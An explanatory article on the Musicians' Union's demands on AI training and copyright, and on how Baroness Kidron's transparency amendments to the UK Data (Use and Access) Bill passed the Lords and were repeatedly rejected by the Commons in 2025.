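# Naomi Pohl, the Musicians' Union and the AI amendments to the UK Data (Use and Access) Bill

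## What the Musicians' Union wanted from AI law before the vote of January 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was a British bill mainly about data protection. The House of Lords voted five times for amendments by Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, that would have made AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they use. The House of Commons removed or rejected the amendments each time, and the bill became law without them in June 2025. The Musicians' Union (MU), the UK trade union for musicians, backed the amendments, but its own demands on AI were older than the bill and went further than disclosure. It wanted musicians, including those who no longer own the rights to their music, to decide whether a company may train AI on it.

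The union dates from 1893, has about 35,000 members and is affiliated to the Labour Party, which came into government in July 2024. Its General Secretary, Naomi Pohl, holds an elected post with a five-year term. According to her profile at the TUC (the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions), she joined the MU in 2009 and in March 2022 became the first woman to win the post. In Music Teacher's *MU column Q&A with Naomi Pohl*, she said that members should lead union policy through committees and conferences, and that her own duties include representing them to government and the industry. Her 2024 speeches on AI follow a position that the union had set out in writing a year earlier.

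### What UK copyright law required

Developers train a model to generate music by adjusting it to very large numbers of existing works, such as recordings and lyrics, until it can produce plausible new ones. This normally requires copying the works, and copyright gives the owner control over copying. The UK government's consultation paper *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (17 December 2024) states that copying for training "requires a licence from the relevant right holders unless an exception applies".

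Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets people copy a work for this purpose without the owner's permission if they already have lawful access to it, but only for non-commercial research. The European Union's exception also covers commercial activity, though owners can expressly reserve their rights, according to the law firm Linklaters' note *UK government proposes copyright and AI reform mirroring EU approach*. On its face, section 29A does not seem to cover a company that trains a music generator in Britain in order to sell it.

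Some developers disagreed, arguing that existing exceptions covered their training in the UK, or that they trained in other countries and UK law did not apply. Rights holders (the copyright owners, in music often a label or a publisher) rejected both arguments. UK Music (2024), the umbrella body for the British music industry, insisted in a November briefing that current law always requires users to obtain express consent first. The government described the basic rule in similar terms, but called its application to AI "disputed" and expected the courts to take several years to settle the matter. It pointed to Getty Images' case against the AI company Stability AI, then before the High Court.

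The developers' argument about territory was more awkward for musicians than their other argument. Copyright law applies where the copying happens. The UK government accepted that leading developers trained their models in countries with clearer or more permissive rules, and that UK law therefore did not oblige them to respect rights there. A British songwriter could be right about section 29A and still have no claim in the UK against the developer of a model trained in California. She might not even know she had a grievance, because developers disclosed little about their sources. Kidron's amendments targeted this lack of disclosure.

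### Creator consent

The union set out its position in *Motion 43 AI* (2023), which it submitted to the TUC's annual Congress. The union accepts in the motion that AI can be a powerful tool, but warns that it could limit the careers and income of composers, featured artists and session players. It first demands that under any licensing scheme for training, the people who made the music, "not just the current rights holders", should decide whether a developer uses it. Creators who agree should receive a "fully fair share" of the money. The rights should also be unwaivable and stay with the creators.

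"Unwaivable" is an important word in that list because without it, a label could put a waiver into its standard contract, and a new artist with little bargaining power would sign the right away.

Congress merged the MU's motion with other unions' motions into a composite titled *Motion 42 and amendment, 43, 44 and amendment and 45 and amendment*. The Communication Workers Union moved it and the MU seconded it. The composite kept all three of the MU's demands and added a call for labels on creative work made by AI. It passed, according to the Morning Star's *TUC Congress backs more protections for musicians from artificial intelligence*. The paper quoted the MU delegate Robert Scott, who told Congress that nobody could stop the adoption of AI but that it had arrived with "virtually no legislation around it". He wanted AI companies to pay for the music they used.

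The demand makes sense only because the music business separates ownership from authorship. Artists who sign to a label, and songwriters who sign to a publisher, commonly hand over control of their rights, while session musicians receive a one-off fee. Pohl gave an example from streaming when Chris Jarvis of the news site Left Foot Forward interviewed her at the TUC Congress in September 2024. *How the Musicians' Union wants to make streaming fair for artists* quotes her as saying that a string player on an Adele track might have earned £130 for the session and no share of the streaming income. If AI licensing followed the same pattern, the label would take the new revenue and the string player would get none of it, even though her playing had helped to train a substitute for her.

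Pohl told Jarvis that members feared AI as "an existential threat to their careers". She wanted developers to need consent from individual creators and performers before training on their work, and she wanted a new right over voice and image to protect them against deepfakes. She said labels and publishers believed they already held the rights to license their catalogues for training. The union had asked whether they would then pay performers once or continuously, and what share performers would get, but had received no answer.

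Pohl made the same case at the Labour Party conference later that month. The Labour Party's *CAC Report Wednesday 2024* (2024), the agenda for the closing day, lists "AI and Automation" as a subject for debate. Complete Music Update's *Musicians face “David and Goliath” battle with AI companies* (2024) reported that Pohl acknowledged the "extraordinary benefits" of AI across many industries but described "a David and Goliath battle" in music, in which "big tech and major international corporations ride roughshod over the livelihoods and rights" of music makers. She told delegates that models that could generate endless new pieces were already taking work from members, and that there was "no deal for our members and no mechanism for them to be paid".

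At the conference, the union sought creator consent, clear labelling of AI-generated content, and fair payment for performers and creators from AI music revenue. Delegates passed a motion backed by the Musicians' Union, Unite and the shopworkers' union USDAW. The motion mainly called on government to balance the interests of workers and businesses as AI develops, while the demands specific to music came from Pohl and her union.

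Pohl sharply criticised record companies, saying they "can't rely on rights-grab contracts signed before AI music existed" as proof of consent. The union disagrees with the labels and publishers on this point. Complete Music Update explained that the industry largely agreed that AI companies should get permission from copyright owners, but was split over whether they also needed consent from the people who made the music but do not own it. If they did, a label negotiating with an AI company would first need the consent of its artists, songwriters and session players.

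Ordinary copyright principle supports the labels, because an owner may sell or license what it owns, and somebody who has sold a right does not usually keep a veto. Getting consent from every player on decades of recordings would also be slow and expensive, and some players would be impossible to find. Pohl's point about old contracts is a good answer to the first argument, at least for artists who signed when nobody could have priced this use, but it is a weaker answer to the second. The dispute continued after the bill. In June 2026, according to AXS TV's *31 Music Groups Warn Labels and Publishers to Stop Misusing Artist Rights*, a coalition of artists', songwriters' and managers' organisations was still demanding that labels and publishers stop negotiating AI deals without creators' meaningful consent.

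### The government's consultation

In 2022, a Conservative government proposed a copyright exception for AI that gave owners no way to opt out (Complete Music Update, 2024), so developers could have trained on any copyrighted work. The Conservatives dropped the plan after a backlash from the creative industries, and an attempt to get the technology and creative sectors to agree a voluntary code also failed. Labour revived the exception and added an opt-out, which it hoped would placate the creative industries, according to Complete Music Update (2025).

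The consultation ran for ten weeks, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, and offered four options:

- Option 0 was to do nothing. Ministers thought that this would prolong the legal uncertainty for both sides.
- Option 1 was to require a licence in all cases. Firms offering services in the UK could not have escaped the rule by training abroad. The government thought this highly likely to make Britain less competitive than the EU and the US, and saw a risk that some of the most capable models would not be available in the country.
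- Option 2 was a broad exception for data mining, commercial use included, with few or no restrictions. It would have suited developers, but owners could neither have controlled the use of their works nor charged for it.
- Option 3 was a data mining exception with an opt-out. Developers could train on anything to which they had lawful access, including material on the open internet, unless a rights holder had reserved the work. The government preferred this option.

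The case for option 3 rested on the weakness of the existing law, since a strict British rule earns British musicians nothing if developers train elsewhere. The UK government reasoned that an opt-out would let owners who cared reserve their works and then sell licences, and would give developers a legal reason to train in the UK. Ministers also promised not to introduce the exception without measures to make developers disclose what they trained on. They conceded that it was unclear how far the EU's opt-out, the model for their own, had led to more licensing.

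None of the four options included creator consent. Option 1, the closest to what the music industry as a whole was asking for, required a licence from the rights holder, which for much recorded music is the label. The union's central demand could at best have come in indirectly, through a question about whether government should support "good licensing practice".

The exception was never in the Data (Use and Access) Bill, although some press reports and papers describe it as part of the bill, as if the Lords had been trying to strike it out. The government introduced the bill in October 2024, two months before the consultation opened, and ministers wrote in the consultation paper that they had "not settled on the precise nature of that intervention", or of any legislation that it might need. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026, also keeps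 the two apart. It treats option 3 as a consultation proposal, which most respondents rejected, and copyright as a subject that came up in debate on the bill while the consultation was open. Kidron's amendments would have added duties to a bill that did not change the rules on training.

### The union's case against the opt-out

Almost the whole music business opposed option 3. The MPA, the music publishers' trade body, rejected any exception for AI training "even with an opt out" in *Government proposes copyright exception for AI*. UK Music had objected in November that an opt-out assumes a right to use the work and leaves individuals to ask for their content back, when developers should have to seek permission. The MU also belonged to the Council of Music Makers, alongside bodies for songwriters, featured artists, managers and producers. Music Week's *Music industry voices concerns as UK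 government launches consultation on copyright* shows that the Council responded separately from the owners' organisations.

The union published its objections on Friday 24 January 2025, days before the Lords first voted on Kidron's amendments. Law360's *Music Union Warns Gov't Over AI Copyright Exception* (2025) quotes the union comparing the proposal to "standing on your driveway negotiating with a burglar" over belongings already loaded into the van. The comparison assumes that the earlier copying was theft, which developers disputed. Its point about timing is stronger, because an opt-out mainly governs future copying and developers had already trained on enormous quantities of music. The union therefore wanted any scheme to apply "entirely retrospectively", with payment for works already taken and a power to stop their continued use. It expected technology firms to reply that removing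 works from a finished model was too difficult and too costly.

The union's second objection was that nobody knew who would be able to opt out. The government's own paper supports this concern, saying that whoever controls the reservation of rights will often "not be the original creator or performer" but the company to which they have licensed their work. The paper added that musicians could negotiate over AI in their contracts, but it also recorded complaints that companies bundle such terms with others or word them vaguely. In practice, then, a signed artist's label would have controlled the opt-out. The label could also have opted out and then licensed the music for AI training without asking the artist, since ministers expected owners to reserve their rights so that they could sell licences.

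Under the government's proposal, musicians who own their work would have to reserve their rights in machine-readable form. Law360 reported the union's worry that this would penalise sole traders and small businesses, who lack the staff to tag a catalogue or negotiate licences. The worry was well founded, given the tools of the time. The most widely used was robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated crawlers should avoid. It works at the level of the site, so it does not cover a reservation attached to a single song, and it is of little help to a musician whose recordings are on other people's sites. Tagging one copy of a recording also does not protect untagged copies, a gap that the government acknowledged and asked respondents how to fill.

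The union also questioned whether the exception was needed. It argued that people might accept the use of private medical data to find cures, but that nobody had presented a comparable benefit to society from AI-generated music. Option 3, however, covered data mining for every purpose, and ministers defended it by pointing to growth and investment across the economy, rarely mentioning the merits of AI-generated songs. The union's argument therefore supported excluding music from the exception, but was not enough to justify rejecting the exception entirely.

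By then, with a month left in the consultation, the MU was talking to politicians, other unions and the rest of the music industry about a remedy.

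## What the amendments would have required, and why the union backed them

On 28 January 2025, four days after the union published its objections to the opt-out, Kidron put her amendments to the House of Lords. They left the law on AI training unchanged and aimed to make developers obey it, chiefly by requiring them to disclose the material they had used. The government opposed the amendments, but the Lords passed them by 145 votes to 126, Press Gazette reported.

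### The January package

The House of Lords' *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2025) sets out the amendments as five new clauses and one small addition to an existing clause. Four of the new clauses would have taken effect through regulations. The Secretary of State would have had six months from the passing of the Act to lay drafts before Parliament, and both Houses would then have had to approve them. Developers would therefore not have had to disclose anything on the day the bill became law.

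The regulations were to cover operators of web crawlers (programs that go from page to page copying what they find) and of general-purpose AI models whose services had links with the UK. Kidron took that test from the Online Safety Act 2023, under which a service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK market. Her package did not define "general-purpose", so a company whose model generates only music might have argued that it did not have to disclose anything.

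Amendment 61 would have required operators to comply with UK copyright law "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place. The requirement would have covered every stage from collecting the data to retrieval-augmented generation, where a finished model looks up outside material while it answers a question. Developers with services in Britain could no longer have argued that UK law did not apply to training abroad.

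Amendment 62 would have required operators of web crawlers to publish each crawler's name, owner and purposes, the companies that received its data, and a contact for complaints. Operators would also have had to run separate crawlers for search and for AI training, and to make sure that blocking a crawler did not make a site harder to find. If one crawler does both jobs, a musician who blocks it to keep the songs on her website out of the training data also removes the site from search results.

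Amendment 63 contained the transparency duty. It would have required developers to disclose the web addresses their crawlers had visited, the type and origin of the training material, how and when they had obtained it, and "information that can be used to identify individual works". Developers would have had to update this information monthly and make it accessible to copyright owners on request.

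Amendment 64 would have made the Information Commission, which the bill created to replace the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as data protection regulator, responsible for enforcement. The Commission could have demanded information, inspected a company, ordered it to change its conduct and imposed the highest fines in data protection law: £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Copyright owners harmed by a company's failure to disclose could also have sued for damages or an injunction. Complete Music Update's *UK government is “giving away the property rights” of creators, warn Lords* (2025) described this more broadly as a right to sue AI companies over infringement, but a claim for the copying itself would still have rested on ordinary copyright law, which amendment 61 would have extended abroad.

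Amendment 65 would have required the government to report within 18 months on technical ways to prevent and detect unauthorised scraping, and amendment 44A would have made the regulator account for its own performance.

The package did not settle the argument over the opt-out. Baroness Stowell, a Conservative about to step down as chair of the Lords communications and digital committee, told the House that it could work with either an opt-in or an opt-out, according to the official record, Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2025). Kidron's later evidence to the Commons, *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, presented the clauses as a way to keep the existing law. Stowell was right about the text, because amendment 61 required compliance with UK copyright law, whatever that law was at the time. An opt-out would also have needed disclosure, because owners who reserved their rights would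 have had no other way to check that developers respected them.

The Earl of Devon, a copyright litigator, supported the package but doubted that it was strictly necessary. He thought the courts would protect creators if Parliament gave them time. He compared developers who train abroad to the Scottish booksellers of the 1720s and 1730s, who flooded the English market with copies and argued that English copyright did not apply to presses in Scotland. For the government, Lord Vallance accepted that creators had "very strong and legitimate concerns" but called legislation "premature" while the consultation was open, Complete Music Update reported.

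### Why disclosure mattered to musicians

Kidron argued that the law was clear but that creators could not use it. A musician who sues for infringement has to show that the developer copied her work, and she can bargain only with a developer that believes it must pay. A company that trains in secret has little reason to fear a lawsuit, and so little reason to buy a licence. Kidron argued that making companies disclose the individual works they used would expose illegal copying and push them towards licensing.

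The record labels' trade body, BPI (2025), made the same argument in more practical terms. It told the Commons committee that its members could hardly license or litigate without work-by-work information. It wanted developers to disclose where and when they had obtained each recording, their legal basis for using it, and enough detail to identify it, such as the artist's name, the track title or the ISRC (the standard code for a recording).

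Pohl has also linked record-keeping to payment. In the American National Music Council's *Voices on Generative AI*, an undated series of short interviews, she discusses the need to keep records of the works that go into generative AI systems, along with consent, transparency, and ways of paying creators and distributing the money. In another clip, she discusses keeping a recording's metadata intact so that the people who made it receive credit and payment. Metadata is the information attached to a recording that identifies it and its makers.

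The union's own demands depended on such records. In its January statement on the opt-out, as Law360 reported it, the union asked for payment for past scraping, which nobody can calculate without knowing which works developers took. Creator consent also depends on these records, since a musician cannot object to a use she doesn't know about. The union later made disclosure an explicit demand when it submitted *Motion 64 Copyright reform* (2025) to the TUC, calling for developers to be required to report which copyright works they trained on.

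Kidron told peers that "the copyright of career highs pays for the costs of a freelance life", according to The Independent's *Government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI data scraping*. This fits a songwriter with one hit better than it fits session musicians, who often have no copyright in the hits they play on. Her amendments would have done much less for them.

### An invented example: one violinist, two recordings

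Asha is a hypothetical violinist. In 2016 she played on a pop single for a one-off fee and signed her rights in the performance over to the label, which owns the recording. In 2021 she released an EP that she wrote, performed and paid for herself, and she owns all of it. A Californian company copies both from the internet, uses them to train a general-purpose model that can generate music, and sells subscriptions in Britain. Without a disclosure law, Asha would probably never find out that the company had used her recordings.

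Amendment 62 would have let her look up the company's crawler and learn that it gathered material for AI training, what other firms received the data, and where to complain. That would have given her reason to suspect that the company had copied her music, but not proof.

Amendment 63 would have given Asha the proof, at least for the EP. As its owner, she could have requested the address from which the company took the recording, the period in which it did so, and details that identified the work. The single would have been harder to trace because the entry would probably have named the singer and not her, so she would have had to recognise the track from her own records of the session. She might not have seen the entry, because the amendment guaranteed access only to copyright owners. Unless the regulations had opened the information to everyone, she would have depended on the label to tell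 her.

Amendment 61 would have let a British court apply UK copyright law to the copying in California. Asha could then have sued for infringement of the EP, or used the threat of a claim to negotiate a licence, though the company could still have argued that an exception covered its training. Any claim over the single would have belonged to the label.

If the company had refused to disclose anything, amendment 64 would have allowed Asha, as owner of the EP, to sue over the refusal. She would have had to prove a loss, perhaps the licence fee she could have charged, which is difficult without the missing information. Kidron's package did not include the tougher rule that BPI wanted, under which a court would presume infringement if a developer had failed to keep and disclose proper records, unless the developer could prove otherwise.

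UK law also gives performers rights over the copying of their recorded performances, separately from copyright. If Asha had kept these rights in the single, the disclosed information might have helped her bring a claim under the existing law. She would still have had no claim under amendment 64, which gave "any copyright owner" the right to sue.

Finally, suppose the label found the single in the company's disclosures. It could have sued, or sold the company a licence for its whole catalogue. Asha could have refused a licence for the EP, which she owned, but she could not have stopped the label from licensing the single, and her contract would have determined whether she received any of the money. A requirement for creator consent would have given her a veto over the single. The union wanted that requirement, and the Council of Music Makers' *Five fundamentals for music and AI* also demands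 it, but Kidron's amendments did not include it.

Disclosure could still have helped the union represent Asha. If the union knew which recordings a developer had used, it could ask the label what the label had received for them and press for the players' share.

### The objections to the duty

A general-purpose model may train on billions of items. Copyright arises automatically, so most of the blog posts, photographs and forum comments among them have an owner, but few identify who it is. Amendment 63 would have required developers to sort through these items and update the results every month, and musicians would then have had to find their own work in them. Chris Bryant, the data protection minister, who also held a post in the culture department, told MPs on 7 May that dumping "a list of millions and millions of URLs" would be "neither effective nor proportionate", according to the transcript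 from Westminster Brief. He added that the ICO had neither the skills nor the resources to police the duty, and that transparency rules without effective enforcement were "worse than useless".

Kidron answered that a developer with licences already has the records, so only companies acting illegally would find disclosure a burden. She also pointed out that the ICO had spent part of 2024 studying the scraping of personal data for AI, and thought the cost of expanding it would be small compared with a creative sector worth £126 billion. Her argument about the burden works well for commercial recordings, which have standard codes and known owners, but it is weak for the rest of the web, where a developer could not have bought a licence for every forum comment. According to Hansard, Baroness Harding, a Conservative supporter, noted that DeepSeek, a new Chinese model, gave no answer about what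 happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and she took this as a sign that companies can control content when they want to. But blocking an answer is much easier than tracing billions of inputs. A duty limited to commercially published works would have met much of the objection, but amendment 63 had no such limit.

Developers also feared that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. Google made this objection in its response to the government's consultation, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Companies compete partly through their choice of training data, and a full list would let a rival copy the selection without the expense of working it out. Kidron thought the fear "laughable". In her view, the valuable secrets lay in how a company curates and weights its data, and each copyright owner would learn only whether the company had used their own work.

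Her first point partly helps the other side, since a detailed list of sources reveals much about curation. The second is a good answer, but the amendment did not guarantee it. It required developers to disclose the addresses crawled and the material used, and let ministers decide how this would be published. In the January debate, Lord Freyberg, who had signed the amendments, suggested a compromise in which representatives of creators would see the information in confidence. That would protect developers from their rivals, and it might have suited session players better than the amendment did, because a union could represent them whether or not they owned the recording.

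The objection about training abroad was partly about investment. The technology trade body techUK said disclosure requirements could discourage international companies from investing and developing products in Britain, according to Charles Russell Speechlys. Kidron replied that technology firms had made such threats "again and again without foundation", and that the EU's AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act already imposed rules on foreign companies serving local users. BPI added that without such a rule, companies that licensed music would have to compete with others that had avoided UK law by training elsewhere.

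These replies are persuasive for a company with British subscription revenue to lose. They are much weaker for models that people can download and run on their own computers, as Complete Music Update observed of DeepSeek. A fine means little to a developer with no business in the country, and people would keep using their copies whatever the regulator ordered.

### The Commons removes the clauses

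The bill reached the Commons with Kidron's clauses in it. On 12 February the Scottish National Party MP Pete Wishart, a former member of the rock group Runrig, asked the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to promise to keep them. Kyle made no promise and pointed to the consultation, which he expected to lead to separate legislation. Anneliese Midgley, a Labour MP and a member of the Musicians' Union, asked how her own government could defend "taking money away from British musicians" and giving it to technology companies, according to Complete Music Update's *MPs urge government to maintain AI and copyright amendments in Data Bill* (2025).

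The campaign outside Parliament focused on the opt-out. Fortune (2025) reported that on 25 February, the day the consultation closed, the major newspapers carried identical protest covers, and Kate Bush, Damon Albarn, Annie Lennox and other musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios.

Two weeks later, on 11 March, the government used its majority in the Commons committee to remove the clauses. According to *UK government ditches AI copyright protection proposals from data bill* (Hersey, 2025), Bryant said that ministers supported many of the recent amendments to the bill in principle but that the amendments did not belong in this legislation. Tom Kiehl, chief executive of UK Music, called for an urgent rethink (UK Music, 2025).

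Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, tabled the package again as new clauses 2 to 6 for the 7 May debate, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled a disclosure clause of his own. Musicians and politicians rallied opposite Parliament that day. UK Music's *Creative Industries and Politicians Join Forces at Parliament with Urgent Call* (2025) lists the producer Giles Martin, the violinist Braimah Kanneh-Mason, Collins, Sobel and Wishart among those there, but does not mention Pohl or the MU. Kiehl said that UK Music was "strongly backing" the amendments and wanted greater transparency from AI companies. Martin objected to the opt-out, calling it "absolutely crazy" that anyone could take a work unless its owner stopped them.

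In the chamber, Bryant argued that Parliament should legislate on copyright and AI "in the round rather than piecemeal", after considering more than 11,500 responses to the consultation. He also accused the campaigners of inconsistency for insisting that the law was clear while wanting to change it. According to Westminster Brief, he said new clause 2 merely told people to obey the law. He overlooked the wording that extended UK law to copying in other countries. The disclosure clauses were also consistent with the campaigners' view that the law was clear, because even a clear right can be impossible to enforce without disclosure.

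Bryant had a better argument about timing. Disclosure was one of several connected questions in the consultation, and a duty passed in May might not have fitted the law that followed. But the government had no date for that law, and developers were still training models. The government offered new clauses 16 and 17, which required an economic impact assessment and, within a year of the bill becoming law, reports on technical solutions, developers' access to data, transparency and licensing, but did not require developers to disclose any of the works they used.

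The opposition MPs failed to restore Kidron's measures, and the Commons passed the bill without them. Complete Music Update wrote in *UK’s Data Bill passes without creative industries’ demands for copyright and AI* (2025) that the Lords might "have one more go", but that the government would probably get its way.

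## The exchange between Lords and Commons, 12 May to 11 June 2025

After both Houses have passed a bill, it goes back and forth between them until they agree on the text, a stage parliamentarians call ping-pong. At each turn a House can accept the other's change, reject it or offer a different wording. Peers usually give way in the end because, unlike MPs, they are not elected. The Data (Use and Access) Bill had started in the Lords, so the Commons version, without Kidron's clauses, went back there first.

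### 12 and 14 May: disclosure alone

Kidron tried to restore only part of her January package, keeping the transparency duty and dropping the clause that applied UK copyright law to training abroad, according to Complete Music Update's *House Of Lords puts transparency obligation for AI companies back into Data* (2025). Her new text, amendment 49B, would have made ministers write regulations requiring developers to tell copyright owners what text and data they had used at each stage of building and running a model. She told peers that it "would not change copyright". The Conservative front bench, which had abstained on her earlier amendments, now supported her, and the Lords passed 49B by 272 votes to 125.

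Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister handling the bill in the Lords, objected that this would be "piecemeal" legislation ahead of the consultation's results, according to the BBC's *Peers demand more protection from AI for creatives*. Baroness Freeman, who sits without a party, replied that owners would need to know what went into the models whatever copyright rules ministers chose. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*, a republished extract from Hansard, includes her speech. Her argument holds for the principle of disclosure but not for all the details. An opt-out scheme, for instance, would need a record of which works owners had reserved, unlike a pure licensing scheme.

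Lord Brennan, a former Labour MP, declared in the same debate that he belonged to the Musicians' Union and the Ivors Academy, which represents songwriters and composers. He said efforts to improve pay in music were "not just about rights holders". He urged ministers to address transparency in this bill instead of waiting several years for another.

In *Baroness Kidron's AI Bill Amendments Pass in Lords*, Oyama (2025) reports that more than 400 creative people and businesses had signed an open letter asking the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, to back Kidron. Complete Music Update named Elton John, Coldplay and Paloma Faith among the signatories, but did not mention Pohl or the union. It quoted Kiehl of UK Music, who called the vote a "sensational result". The MU is one of UK Music's ten members, as Kiehl told a UK Parliament committee, but his reaction is a poor guide to Pohl's view because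 the members also include the labels' and publishers' trade bodies, which disagree with the union about creator consent.

On 14 May the Deputy Speaker told MPs that 49B engaged the financial privilege of the Commons, its right to reject a Lords amendment because it would cost public money. Complete Music Update's *Data Bill ping pong continues as government says 'financial privilege' trumps AI* (2025) reports that ministers argued that implementing the duty would take time and therefore money. MPs could still have accepted the amendment, and the Deputy Speaker said that she would then record that the House had waived its privilege, according to the transcript from Westminster Brief. The government declined to waive it and used its majority to reject 49B. The division involved 465 MPs, according to Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that analyses Commons votes. Kidron accused ministers of "playing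 parliamentary chess" with people's livelihoods.

Bryant also argued against the amendment on its merits. He said it would do nothing for months because ministers would first have to write the regulations. He was right about the delay, but the government's own plan was slower. He also objected that the amendment left ministers to devise the enforcement, which in any other field would take a whole bill. He wanted to finish the data bill and then bring AI companies and creative businesses together in two working parties, one on transparency and one on technical standards.

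He admitted to "some sympathy" with 49B on one point, that Getty Images could afford to go to court over its pictures while an individual artist could not. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, gave him another reason to act quickly, saying that some developers were pretending to negotiate licences with the owners whose works they were scraping.

The Observer had reported that the opt-out was no longer the technology secretary's preferred option, and Anneliese Midgley asked Bryant to confirm this in Parliament. He would say only that ministers were "open-minded". Later in the debate he said he thought of her as a musician because of her union membership.

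### 19 and 22 May: a duty that would wait for the report

Kidron then rewrote the amendment to remove the grounds on which ministers had invoked financial privilege. The new version, 49D, would still have required developers to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which of their works they had used and how they had obtained them, according to InPublishing's *Peers vote in favour of AI transparency amendment*. But she tied the duty to the government's promised report on copyright and AI, and left out enforcement powers.

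The Lords passed it on 19 May by 287 votes to 118, a larger majority than a week earlier. The Independent counted 18 Labour peers voting against the government. One was Lord Watson, a former deputy leader of the party and now chair of UK Music. According to Parallel Parliament, he worked the titles of Elton John songs into his speech and said that ministers had still not heard what creators needed from the bill.

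On 22 May the Deputy Speaker ruled that the redrafted amendment still engaged financial privilege, and the Commons rejected it. The only reason the Commons gave, printed in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, was that it "would involve charges on public funds". Kidron later complained that the Commons had set "a very low bar" for using the privilege. She had a point, since almost any new duty on government takes up officials' time. The procedure also spared ministers from giving the Lords a formal answer on transparency.

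Peter Kyle answered in the debate and conceded more than Bryant had. He regretted that the consultation had clashed with the bill, and that naming a preferred option had made him seem to take a side. According to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), he said he had believed that an opt-out could bring the two sides together, but "I now accept that that is not the case". The union had published its objections to the opt-out four months earlier. Kyle's statement was the biggest change in the government's position during ping-pong, though it had no legal force and he did not say what would replace the opt-out.

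Several Labour MPs asked Kyle to take a backstop power, which would have let ministers impose transparency rules later without a new bill. He refused, saying that his successors might use such a power in very different ways and that Parliament should approve a full set of measures instead. He promised expert working groups on transparency, licensing and technical standards.

### 2 and 3 June: a statement and a draft bill

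By the third round Kidron had dropped her demand for a duty on developers. Amendment 49F would have required the Secretary of State, within three months of the publication of the government's report, to make a statement to the Commons on matters including the scale of copyright infringement in AI training. By the same deadline, the Secretary of State would have had to publish a draft bill on infringement, transparency and enforcement, which Parliament would examine before the government introduced the final version. At that stage the report was due within a year of the Data Bill becoming law, so the draft might not have appeared until 15 months after that. The amendment would not have given musicians any new rights.

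The Lords passed the amendment on 2 June. Only 116 peers voted with the government, and Lord Dobbs, a Conservative who wrote *House of Cards*, said that just one peer had spoken for the government in the debate.

This version did avoid financial privilege, so the Commons had to explain why it rejected 49F the next day, by 317 votes to 185 according to Beyond the Vote. It said that the reports already promised made the statement unnecessary, and that it was "not appropriate" to require draft legislation within three months.

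Bryant's main objection was constitutional. He told MPs that no Parliament can bind its successor, and that he knew of no bill that had required a later bill and specified what must be in it. According to Westminster Brief, he asked who would decide whether the draft had met the conditions. The argument is weak, because under 49F Parliament could still have changed or rejected the draft, or repealed the duty to publish it. Section 16 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 had also set a precedent. It gave ministers six months to publish a draft bill on environmental principles and listed what the bill had to contain.

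Bryant was more convincing on speed and scope. A draft bill adds a stage, so it could delay the final law. The 11,500 responses to the consultation also covered matters that Kidron's amendments did not touch, such as whether anybody should own the copyright in an AI-generated song. A prominent figure in music had told him in detail what transparency would require in music, and that publishing would need something completely different. All of this supports legislating for the whole subject at once, provided that the legislation comes. But when an MP asked for a timetable, Bryant said only "as soon as possible".

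Polly Billington, a Labour MP, reminded Bryant that Parliament had acted early in the past. The Digital Economy Act 2010 included what MPs called the Napster clause, after the music-sharing service, which gave ministers a reserve power in case illegal downloading began to hollow out the music industry. Bryant replied that MPs can only accept or reject regulations of this kind, not amend them, and that the rules would probably need a new offence to enforce them.

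He also appealed to the rights of the elected House. He said that both main parties had committed to the data bill before the 2024 election without planning to include copyright, and that the Lords were now holding up the bill over something it did not contain.

Ministers disagreed about whether the existing law was clear. Kyle had told MPs it was "very certain" but unfit for the digital age. Bryant now said everyone agreed it was clear, but the next day Jones called it "complex and disputed". Jones's description gave the government a better argument for waiting than Bryant's, which supported Kidron's case for disclosure.

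### 4 June: the Lords insist

When the bill came back to the Lords on 4 June, Jones offered earlier deadlines and a wider scope for the government's reports, along with a progress statement. Kidron instead moved that the House insist on 49F.

In the earlier rounds the Lords had always sent back a new text instead of insisting, which means returning the same one. If the Lords insist and the Commons then insists on its own position without offering an alternative, this is called double insistence, and the bill normally falls. The risk was greater than usual because the Parliament Acts, which let the Commons override the Lords after a delay, do not apply to bills that start in the Lords.

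Jones accused Kidron's supporters of being willing to take the "unprecedented" step of trying to collapse the bill. She listed what would be lost with it: a scheme to preserve the online data of children who have died, new offences of creating intimate deepfakes, and measures that she said would add £10 billion to the economy and save the NHS 140,000 hours a year. She said the Commons had made its view clear several times and that its primacy was "absolutely paramount".

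Kidron answered that only the Commons could kill the bill. Parallel Parliament records her saying that MPs could accept 49F, propose an alternative, or insist again and let the bill fall. She had checked with the Public Bill Office, which advises members on procedure, that her motion alone could not wreck the bill. She resented the suggestion that she would sacrifice the measures for bereaved parents, because she had campaigned for those measures herself. She promised not to press the matter again, whatever the Commons did.

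Others disputed that the Lords were breaking with convention. Lord Russell of Liverpool said that since 1997, 14 bills that started in the Lords had gone through three or more rounds of ping-pong, and two of them had gone through five. Under the Salisbury convention, peers do not block what the governing party promised in its manifesto. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, denied that the bill was a manifesto commitment, so in his view the convention did not apply.

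Lord Knight, a Labour peer, voted with the government on this issue for the first time. His reasons were that Parliament was "perilously close" to losing a bill he thought Britain needed, partly so that the EU would keep letting personal data flow to the UK, that it was time to listen to the elected House, and that the government had shifted its position slightly. He still thought the government had handled the issue "appallingly".

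Brennan had supported Kidron throughout, but he would not vote to insist either. After 23 years as an MP, he believed that the Lords should give way once the Commons had taken a firm view. He also thought 49F was too weak to guarantee transparency. Lord Rooker, another Labour peer and former MP, interrupted to say that the government had so far given MPs only a yes or no, and that insisting would force it to offer them a choice.

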